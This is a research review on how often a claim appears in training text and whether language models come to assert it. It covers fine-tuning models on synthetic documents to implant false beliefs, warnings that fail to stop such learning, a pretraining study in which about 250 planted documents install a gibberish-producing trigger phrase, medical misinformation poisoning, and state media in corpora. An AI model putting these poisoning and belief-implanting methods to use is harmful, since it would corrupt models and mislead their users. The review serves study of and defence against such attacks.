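Frequent claims differ from rare ones in many ways, so a correlation between document counts and answers can't prove that repetition is the cause. Researchers can test this directly by adding false documents to a model's training text. Most researchers do this by fine-tuning, which means training an already pretrained model further on a small, concentrated set of texts. The results may not apply to pretraining, where the same documents would be mixed with trillions of tokens of other text.

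### Implanting a false claim

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 false claims, one at a time. For each claim, another model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated it as true. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. Some claims were plausible, like the claim that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022. Others were subtle technical errors or blatant falsehoods, like the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

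The researchers tested whether models believed the false claims as well as whether they asserted them. After training a model on the claim that cakes usually bake at 450°F (the true figure is 350°F), they asked it about baking, had it write code for a smart oven, and had it estimate a bakery's maintenance costs. They also told models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false, and had another model argue against the claim. Models mostly held to the plausible claims throughout these tests, but often did not hold to the blatant ones. One model asserted the inverse cube law without believing it, since it used the law to solve physics problems but recognised it as false when asked to find the error in a text.

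Models usually began to favour a false claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. For the more plausible claims, 10,000 documents were enough for high scores on direct questions, while scores for blatant falsehoods kept rising with more. Repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well for plausible claims as using a larger set. But for one blatant falsehood, using 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000, with the same amount of training, cut the share of answers that agreed with it from 80% to 50%.

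When Slocum and colleagues made the documents more varied but kept their number at 40,000, the models answered direct questions in almost the same way but became much more likely to apply the claim in tasks that did not mention it. Allen-Zhu and Li had similarly found that varied wording makes a stored fact usable. The number of repetitions may therefore predict what a model states better than it predicts how the model uses the claim.

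A claim's prior plausibility was also a good predictor. Before fine-tuning, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to the false answer in multiple-choice questions. The logarithm of this probability explained about 60% of the variation between claims on most tests. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 were less informative.

The apparent credibility of the sources made no difference. The researchers rewrote the documents to cite well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all, and the model accepted the claims equally often. It mattered more that the documents agreed with each other and stated the claim directly. Li, Cao and colleagues had found that models favour newspapers over novels, but the two sources contradicted each other in that experiment, whereas in this one every document about the claim supported it.

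### Warnings that a claim is false

A model might learn a claim even from documents that reject it. Mayne and colleagues tested this in *Negation Neglect* (May 2026) by fine-tuning models on documents that state a false claim and warn that it is false. The models treated the claims as true about as often as models trained without the warnings did.

Slocum and colleagues had already seen this effect with most of their claims. They put a notice at the top of every document saying it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. In another version, the notice also listed which parts were false. Both versions reduced belief in blatant falsehoods but had little or no effect on more plausible claims. A more conspicuous warning, which said the document was a fake from "Makebelievistan", did not help either.

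The models could interpret the warnings. When shown the documents and asked whether they were trustworthy, the models easily classified them as untrustworthy. During training, the models either did not use this ability or learned the claims despite it.

One possible reason is that training rewards a model for predicting the text after the warning, and that text repeatedly states the false claim. A model could learn to make the claim only after a warning or to make it everywhere. Both would predict the documents equally well, and if no other training text contradicts the claim, nothing penalises making it everywhere. This would also explain why warnings worked better for blatant falsehoods, which conflict with much of what the model has already learned.

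The researchers did prevent a model from learning the false claims by training it on conversations instead of documents. Each conversation began with an instruction to pretend that a set of false facts was true. When they later removed the instruction, the model no longer asserted the claims. The same instruction was less effective at the top of ordinary documents. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the model learn the claims as part of a role, separate from how it normally answers. Part of the reason may be that the model could copy the false facts from the instruction instead of storing them, although the longer warnings also summarised the false claims and did not prevent the model from learning them.

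The labelled documents gave a warning and then presented the claim as fact for hundreds of words. A debunking article usually explains what is true, so these results don't show that debunking articles spread misconceptions. An experiment with real misinformation suggests that this difference matters. In January 2020, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson during the Australian bushfires. Police had actually taken legal action against 183 people over the fires, and had charged only 24 of them with lighting fires deliberately.

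In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained copies of a Qwen3.5 model on the original posts, corrected versions of them, or neutral text, then asked the models for summaries and briefings about the fires. The models trained on the original posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 for corrected posts and 1 of 36 for neutral text. The difference between 3 and 1 is too small to show that the corrected posts made the models more likely to assert arrests.

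A correction may have to replace the false wording, though. Tian and Rizoiu also wrote passages that paired 24 or 183 with "charges" or "arrests for arson".

| Number in the passages | Wording | Answers asserting arson arrests |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | Charges | 0% |
| 183 | Charges | 0% |
| 24 | Arrests for arson | 58% |
| 183 | Arrests for arson | 67% |

Correcting only the number left most of the false story in place. An article that describes what happened instead therefore seems likely to do more good than a warning attached to an unchanged falsehood. But both experiments used fine-tuning or similar further training, and neither tested ordinary debunking articles in pretraining.

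### False answers and decisions based on them

Repeating a falsehood in training can change a model's answers without changing much of its other behavior. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models, with 0.5 billion to 48 billion parameters, on false statements about the capitals of several countries, such as that the capital of France is Berlin, using 1,000 statements for each country. They trained matching models on true statements. To test direct answers, they checked whether a model gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one.

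They then had the models play a guessing game. A model answered seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether a country's capital was among four named cities. A fixed rule then chose, from eight cities, the one that best fit the model's answers. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Prefers the false capital when asked directly | Game picks the false capital, after true statements | Game picks the false capital, after false statements |
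|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100% | 6.9% | 21.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% |

The false statements made models prefer the false capital almost universally on direct questions, but the models' answers in the game rarely pointed to it. By the stricter definition, the models did not believe the falsehood. The implanted claims in *Believe It or Not* carried over to other tasks much better, perhaps because models learned them from varied and detailed documents instead of short statements. No one has compared the two kinds of text in the same game.

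Training on true statements did not always undo the effect of earlier training on false ones. In one experiment, researchers trained models on false statements in place of the true ones, then trained them on the true statements. The models then chose the true capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons, but only 10.8% of the time in the game, slightly less than chance. Models that received the same corrective training but had never seen the false statements scored 88.4% in the game.

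The game picked the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards after correction, so the models had not simply kept the false belief. Their yes-or-no answers had become almost uninformative. In another experiment, where the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, accuracy after correction was 82.7%. Keeping the true statements may have protected the models, but the experiments also differed in other ways. Each correction experiment had only three runs.

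### When the count matters and when the ratio does

These experiments added a fairly large amount of text about each claim. An important question for pretraining is whether a fixed number of false documents has less effect as the rest of the corpus grows.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found a case where a text's share of the training data did not predict whether models learned from it. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text containing a small number of planted documents, designed to teach the models to produce gibberish after a particular phrase. A hundred documents were not enough, but about 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents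 made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

The study did not test false claims, which would probably behave differently. The phrase had no established continuation in the ordinary text, so nothing there contradicted the planted documents. A false claim about a well-known subject is contradicted by documents that state the truth, and a larger corpus usually contains more of them.

To see how much this might matter, suppose someone plants 250 documents and the corpus then grows tenfold without any more planted documents. The table gives the probability a model would assign to the planted answer if it matched the frequencies exactly.

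| Competing documents in the original corpus | Original corpus | Corpus ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 83% | 33% |
| 25,000 | 1% | 0.1% |

The number of times a false claim appears in the pretraining data probably determines whether a model learns it at all, and the ratio of its appearances to those of competing claims then helps determine whether the model asserts it. This is an inference from several experiments, since none has varied the number and the ratio separately for false claims in pretraining.

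In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) varied the ratio of false to true statements while continuing the training of Qwen2.5 models on statements about 52 well-known facts. When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. With 50% false statements, this rose to between 27% and 33%, and with 90% or more it exceeded 55%. Usually another 25% to 35% of answers matched neither the true nor the false answer. If we exclude those answers, assuming they made up 30% of the total, the false answer's share is about 10% with 10% false statements and 43% with 50%, which is close to frequency matching.

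However, the total amount of training stayed the same, so a higher ratio also meant more false statements. The models had also learned the true facts in pretraining, which should have given the truth an advantage, yet Churina and colleagues found that concrete, frequent facts shifted more than specialised ones. True statements about capitals must also have far outnumbered false ones in pretraining, but the false ones still prevailed on direct questions. During concentrated further training, the ratio in the new text can therefore matter more than the ratio across all the text the model has seen.

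Concentrated training can also have side effects that complicate comparisons with pretraining. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) fine-tuned each model on 10,000 documents about a single false fact. The models lost much of their ability to tell real things from fictional ones, although their scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

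A study of pretraining provides better evidence that the ratio matters when claims compete. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on web text that included a small, fixed share of text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The largest model had 1.3 billion parameters, 20 times as many as the smallest, and trained on 20 times as much text, including about 20 times as much slanted text. Both models showed roughly the same preference for the favoured company, particularly when the share of slanted text was higher.

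We would expect this if the ratio determined the preference. But the slanted text for each pair of companies came from only 40 short examples, so further repetition may have stopped having an effect. Ordinary instruction tuning afterwards weakened the preference, especially in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while a 709-million-parameter model kept less than 15%.

### Medical misinformation

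A tiny share of a corpus can be a large share of its text on one subject. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of a model's training tokens with medical misinformation. In a blinded clinical review, the resulting model was more likely to produce medically harmful text.

In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% would be a million tokens, or 2,000 documents of 500 tokens each. That could be more than all the accurate documents about an obscure drug, but it would be a small fraction of those about high blood pressure. According to the study's supplement, terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure are the most frequent medical concepts in the Pile, while the names of specific medications are among the rarest. The 0.001% figure therefore doesn't show how easily a model would learn a particular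 falsehood. A better measure would compare the numbers of false and accurate documents about a treatment.

### State media in training text

Governments can make their own account more common and others rarer by publishing theirs many times and suppressing the rest. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied whether this affects models' answers. They did not classify individual statements as true or false, so the study concerns repeated political messages in general.

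In the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus, about 3.1 million documents (1.64% of the total) shared long passages with news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. That is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of this text had spread elsewhere on the web.

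To test for cause, the researchers continued pretraining Llama 2 13B on three kinds of Chinese text: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics from similar dates, and ordinary web pages. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer about the Chinese government than the original model almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but less so. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the model trained on the most scripted news answered that China is a democracy.

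Llama 2's original training data contained relatively little Chinese text, which may be why so few articles had such a large effect. The effect was strongest in Chinese and weaker in languages that share fewer tokens with it. This fits Gaber and colleagues' finding that facts transfer poorly between languages with different tokens.

Waight and colleagues could not alter the training data of commercial models, so they compared the models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine assistants judged pairs of GPT-3.5 answers without knowing the language of each question. They found the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions that were not about China, the figure was about 50%. The researchers also found the effect with real users' questions, and their project website includes a replication with newer models.

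They then tested 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their main language's speakers. In countries with less press freedom, models tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. *State Media Influences LLM Responses*, a summary of the study, reports that Claude 3 Sonnet's local-language answer was more favourable 75% of the time for the countries with the least press freedom and 54% for those with the most.

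State media may not explain all of these differences. People who write in Chinese may view their government more favourably than people who write about it in English, even without state influence. Training on ordinary Chinese web pages also made Llama 2's answers more favourable to the government, although some of those pages may reflect state influence that the researchers could not detect. Scripted news had a stronger effect, which is the best evidence that state media have an influence beyond that of ordinary Chinese text. But no one has measured the size of that influence by training a commercial model with and without state media.

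The influence of state media also depends on how much other text is available. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found that state media supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur web pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones in a large training corpus, though some of these pages came from outlets classed as independent. In English, state media supplied only 0.19% of pages in 2025, but government-controlled outlets' share of those pages had risen from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025.

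The rise since 2024 came mainly from independent broadcasters blocking web crawlers. The number of pages from controlled outlets changed much less. Controlled outlets can therefore gain a larger share of the training text without publishing more. Some developers try to counteract this by filtering. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes extra filtering of Russian text, on the grounds that Russian law suppresses opposing views on some topics and leaves mostly the state's position online.

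## What weakens the link between frequency and assertion

Developers can make a model's answers depend less on how often a claim appears in raw web text by filtering the training data, repeating sources they trust, training the model further after pretraining, letting it search, having it reason before it answers, or having a model check the answer. Most of these methods help with rare truths. Frequent falsehoods are harder to correct, partly because they can be just as common where a model would look for a correction.

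### Retrieval

Retrieval means searching a collection of documents and adding the results to the model's prompt. It should help most with rare facts, because the search has to find only one good document.

Kandpal and colleagues tested retrieval in 2022 on GPT-Neo models. For each item in Natural Questions, they gave the model the three Wikipedia paragraphs ranked highest by BM25, a standard method that ranks text by the words it shares with the question. Retrieval improved the models' answers regardless of how many relevant documents the pretraining data contained, and it helped most on rare facts. But BM25 was still somewhat more likely to find the answer when the pretraining data had more relevant documents, probably because frequent facts appear in more Wikipedia paragraphs. When the researchers supplied the right paragraph themselves, rare facts were no harder than frequent ones, so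 the remaining dependence on frequency came from the search.

*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan et al., 2026) uses a simulation to estimate how much search could help a newer model, Gemma 4 12B. The model answered only 8.5% of Arabic questions about Arab culture correctly from memory, but 87.3% with an idealised search for the facts it didn't know. The second figure is an upper limit, because the simulation used the correct answers to decide when the model should search, and real searches often fail.

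### Frequency on the live web

Most chatbots now search the web, where a falsehood can also be more common than the truth. In June 2025, a claim spread that China had sent a military cargo plane to Iran. The airline Cargolux denied that any of its flights had entered Iranian airspace, but reputable news outlets repeated the story until it filled the search results. Chatbots then presented it as fact, according to NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. Restricting the search to reputable outlets wouldn't have prevented this.

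NewsGuard's audits of ten leading chatbots show how search can lead them to repeat more false claims. The Decoder reports that the chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of their answers in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Over that year, they gained live search and their refusal rate fell from 31% to zero. Excluding refusals, the 2024 rate was 26% (18/69), so about half of the increase could have come from answering every question. The rest may have come from unreliable search results, or the questions they used to refuse may have been harder. Corrections also rose, from about 51% of responses to 65%. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), search improved some chatbots' answers but made them more likely to spread falsehoods about breaking news.

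A newer test had better results. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) covers 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. On average, the chatbots corrected the falsehood about three-quarters of the time, and they left falsehoods completely unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did. The AI summaries that some search engines show above their results did worse than either, and Bing's failed to correct most of the falsehoods.

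Because the stories were recent, few can have been common in the models' pretraining text. The test therefore mostly measured how well the chatbots searched and judged what they found. Its questions and grading also differed from those of the earlier audits, so the results don't show how much chatbots improved.

The mix of sources online still seemed to matter. Claude cited state-aligned sites more often when it failed to correct a story than when it succeeded. NPR describes a working paper by Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion, in which AI tools gave more inaccurate answers when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones were scarce.

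But a model that searches the web doesn't have to repeat the majority claim. In August 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact published results from a trial in which its reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models about false claims before and after publishing articles about them. Every model that had accepted a fake photograph from a Ryanair flight corrected itself once the article was online. One article can evidently change an answer even if many posts repeat the falsehood, but it doesn't always. Two Gemini models still accepted a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission after Full Fact had debunked it.

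Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in the first five months, but it left out the correct answers, so the count doesn't give an error rate. OpenAI and Google objected that the charity had used developer interfaces, which behave differently from the products most people use, and Google added that some of the Gemini models were out of date. Many of the claims concerned images or videos, and the prompts contained links to posts instead of the files. Some errors may therefore have had little to do with how common a claim was.

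Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a later test in which researchers asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. No model repeated the central misinformation on the more sensitive civic questions, but chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current. Frequency could explain these errors, because an old rule may appear on web pages published over many years while its replacement appears on only a few, but nobody counted the pages.

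Retrieval therefore helps a great deal when a true claim is rare in the pretraining data. It also helps when a false claim is common, if someone has published a correction and the model finds it and gives it enough weight.

### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning can help a model recall a fact it has stored, but it can't supply one the model never learned. Aijaz and colleagues measured the effect of reasoning on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, asking one question about each in Arabic and one in English. They drew eight answers per question and counted a fact as known if at least 75% were correct and unknown if fewer than 25% were. They tested five open models with 8 billion to 120 billion parameters, and 67% to 93% of the facts were unknown in each language. Even among the 10% of facts with the most popular subjects, each model had at least 58% unknown.

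Thinking raised Gemma 4 12B's share of known facts from 6.5% to 9.0% in Arabic and from 10.0% to 11.7% in English. The researchers also varied how much gpt-oss-120B reasoned:

| Reasoning effort | Average tokens of reasoning | Known in Arabic | Known in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 73 | 11.5% | 21.2% |
| Medium | 359 | 14.6% | 23.2% |
| High | 1,420 | 16.1% | 22.9% |

About 20 times as much reasoning added only 4.6 percentage points in Arabic and 1.7 in English. Even these figures may be overestimates, because nearly half of the high-effort responses reached the length limit before the model finished reasoning, and the researchers excluded questions with too few usable answers.

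These gains look small beside those in Calderon and colleagues' study, also on facts from Wikipedia, where thinking recovered roughly half of the encoded facts that models couldn't recall directly. The two results are compatible if the models that Aijaz and colleagues tested had encoded far fewer of the facts. If thinking recovers half of the facts a model has encoded but can't recall, a model that encodes 95% of facts and directly recalls 65% will gain 15 points. One that encodes 15% and recalls 10% will gain 2.5 points, about as much as Gemma gained in Arabic. The frontier models in Calderon and colleagues' study encoded nearly all of its facts, while Aijaz and colleagues tested smaller models on more obscure subjects.

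This explanation is likely but unproven, because Aijaz and colleagues didn't test whether the models had encoded the facts. They argue that the unknown facts are mostly missing from the models, since the models failed all eight attempts on 91% to 98% of them. A simple classifier could also distinguish known from unknown facts using a model's internal activity before it answered. Both results would also be possible if the model had encoded a fact but couldn't recall it. Giving the models the Wikipedia text that leads up to each answer, as Calderon and colleagues did, would help show whether the facts are encoded.

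Two of the three reasoning models wrote about twice as much on unknown Arabic facts as on known ones. At least 98.8% of the reasoning tokens on unknown facts came before a wrong answer. This share is high partly by definition, since a fact counts as unknown only if the model gets it wrong more than three-quarters of the time. Still, it suggests that a model that has trouble recalling an obscure fact would usually do better to search than to keep reasoning.

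There is less evidence on frequent falsehoods. Reasoning can help if it leads the model to recall a less common answer, as it did for some models on ElephantBench, but the model still has to choose that answer over the popular one.

### Choosing and weighting the training text

Developers can also change how often a model is trained on a claim without writing new documents. Suppose 80 web pages repeat a misconception and 20 encyclopedia articles give the truth.

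| Treatment | Exposures to the falsehood | Exposures to the truth | Truth's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use every document once | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Remove half of the web pages | 40 | 20 | 33% |
| Also use each article three times | 40 | 60 | 60% |

If the model matches these frequencies and uses greedy decoding, its answer changes from false to true only in the last row. Removing half of the false pages isn't enough, because the falsehood is still twice as common as the truth.

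Filtering can help with frequent falsehoods, but only if it removes more false pages than true ones. A filter that selects well-written text will keep a well-written falsehood, and the cargo-plane story would have passed a filter based on the source's reputation. Repeating trusted sources also repeats any mistakes in them.

Repeating an encyclopedia in pretraining helps a model with the obscure facts that the encyclopedia contains. This is consistent with a Llama model's large gain on SimpleQA after training on rewritten Wikipedia articles. The repetition doesn't help with a fact that appears only on an amateur website, and a filter may remove the only page that states it.

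Developers could also make more passes over less text. Kandpal and colleagues suggested this in 2022 but did not test it. In a later experiment, too many passes made a small Llama model's factual recall collapse.

Another option is to add corrections to the training data. According to NPR, Wack and other researchers found that including fact-checking articles may greatly improve a model's answers about the falsehoods those articles debunk.

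### Post-training for factual answers

Post-training can reward a model for being right. *Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of doing this with reinforcement learning. The paper's own method, CorVer, scores each sentence by how often the names in it appear together in Wikipedia. FSPO checks each sentence against evidence, and RLFH uses a model to judge individual facts. FoRAG was designed for long answers based on retrieved documents, and KnowRL rewards a model for abstaining when it lacks the knowledge to answer.

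The researchers trained four models with each method on the same 6,621 questions, then tested them on five sets of closed-book questions, including PopQA and TruthfulQA. The table gives their average accuracy.

| Training | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 30.3% | 40.7% | 28.6% | 32.4% |
| FSPO | 33.4% | 44.4% | 29.3% | 34.6% |
| RLFH | 31.3% | 37.6% | 25.9% | 31.8% |
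| FoRAG | 33.4% | 33.5% | 27.0% | 30.6% |
| KnowRL | 24.8% | 36.2% | 20.8% | 30.5% |
| CorVer | 37.7% | 45.5% | 33.2% | 37.7% |

Training for factuality doesn't reliably make a model answer more questions correctly. Three of the four older methods lowered accuracy in most cases, though their designers had other goals, such as better long answers or fewer guesses. Where accuracy did improve, the gains were modest compared with what retrieval can do. A few thousand training questions can't have taught the models many of the tested facts, so the gains probably came from better recall of stored facts or from giving answers in the expected form.

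KnowRL's low scores partly reflect its purpose, since longer training made Qwen3 4B refuse more often and the tests gave no credit for refusing. Refusing prevents some false answers about rare facts but doesn't supply the true ones. It is also less likely to help with a popular misconception, because a model may be confident in an answer it has often seen.

A model can also express doubt about a fact in one language and guess at it in another. Aijaz and colleagues found that when Llama 3.1 8B lacked knowledge of a fact, it expressed doubt 51.5% of the time in Arabic but only 5.0% of the time in English. All five models they tested showed a gap in the same direction.

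The evidence on misconceptions is limited. Fan and colleagues trained six models with CorVer, and the models' accuracy on TruthfulQA rose by an average of 9.6 points. KnowRL lowered accuracy in all four models tested, but this doesn't show that they repeated more misconceptions, because refusals were counted as wrong. Lin and colleagues had originally counted them as truthful. A higher score is also weak evidence, because TruthfulQA is old and public.

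### Corpus counts as a reward and a warning

CorVer uses frequency to make models more accurate. A small model extracts a subject and an object from each sentence of a response, and an Infini-gram index counts how often their words appear close together in Wikipedia. A sentence loses 0.2 points if the count is zero, loses 0.1 if it is between 1 and 4, and gains 0.1 if it is at least 20. Counts from 5 to 19 have no effect. The model receives a separate reward for a correct final answer.

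Fan and colleagues checked 700 sentences by hand to see whether the counts were informative. Only 24% of those with a count of zero were correct, compared with 81% of those with a count of 20 or more. The counts are a useful signal, but scoring sentences by them penalises the 24% of zero-count sentences that are true but rare, and rewards the 19% of high-count sentences that are false but contain names that often appear together.

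The reward for correct answers can offset some of these mistakes. Llama 3.2 3B scored 46.8% on TruthfulQA with both rewards, compared with 40.5% without the corpus reward and 39.8% without the reward for correct answers. All three scores were above its original 36.4%, so rewarding common associations did not make it worse on misconceptions overall. This may be partly because the counts came from Wikipedia, which probably presents fewer misconceptions as fact than ordinary web pages do.

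CorVer raised accuracy on PopQA by an average of 7.0 points for the least popular quarter of subjects and 12.3 points for the most popular quarter, which widened the accuracy gap between them.

Counts can also be used to flag doubtful claims while a model is answering. QuCo-RAG, a 2025 method that Fan and colleagues mention, uses co-occurrence counts to guide retrieval. This seems safer than using counts to set rewards during training. If a rare truth is wrongly flagged because of its low count, the result is an unnecessary search, whereas a wrong reward trains the model to avoid that truth. But checking for low counts will miss a popular falsehood, because the names in it often appear together.

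### Stating a fact and checking it

A model can sometimes recognise a fact that it can't state. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied this by fine-tuning eight open models on ten paraphrases of each of 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. Throughout training, they asked the models to answer questions about the facts and to judge whether proposed answers were right.

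The models learned to judge answers before they could state them. After further training on unrelated facts, their ability to state the answers collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly and levelled off. A model may therefore need fewer exposures to recognise a fact than to state it, which would make checking answers useful for rare facts.

Commercial models showed a similar pattern. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models about share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. They expected the training text to have high coverage of share prices, medium coverage of basketball scores and low coverage of lottery numbers. The models could state and judge well-covered facts, could often only judge less-covered ones, and did badly at both for the least-covered facts. The researchers had no access to the training data, so they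 couldn't confirm the coverage by counting.

For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 stated the right score 50% of the time. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of false ones, for an average of 84%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because guessing gives 50% on a yes-or-no question and almost nothing on an open one. If the model recognised a share k of the scores and guessed on the rest, its average would be

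k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.84

This gives a k of 0.68, which makes the advantage of judging over stating about 18 percentage points instead of 34. Longer reasoning made no meaningful difference to the accuracy of stated answers or to judging overall.

Models check claims less reliably when a fact changes. After the researchers replaced the original answer in the training sentences with a new one, the models stopped stating the old answer but accepted both as correct. Because the models' response depended on how the researchers asked, the new assertion had not become a belief. The training text contained no statement that the old answer was wrong, and web text often lacks such corrections too. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 were also worse at rejecting a false claim about a song's chart position if the song had held that position a week earlier or later.

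The study didn't test popular misconceptions. A model that has often seen a falsehood may accept it when checking claims, as models in McKenna and colleagues' experiments accepted false inferences with familiar conclusions. Checking with a second model only partly solves this problem. On share prices, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were each right more than 90% of the time, but they were wrong together over twice as often as they would have been if their errors were unrelated.

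A second model may be more useful for rare truths, though many facts are missing from both. Aijaz and colleagues compared pairs of models from different families. Of the facts that at least one model in a pair lacked, 75% to 91% were missing from both. But of the facts that at least one model had, only 16% to 61% were in both, so a second model could often supply an answer the first lacked. When the two models give different answers about an obscure fact, someone still has to find a source to tell which is right.
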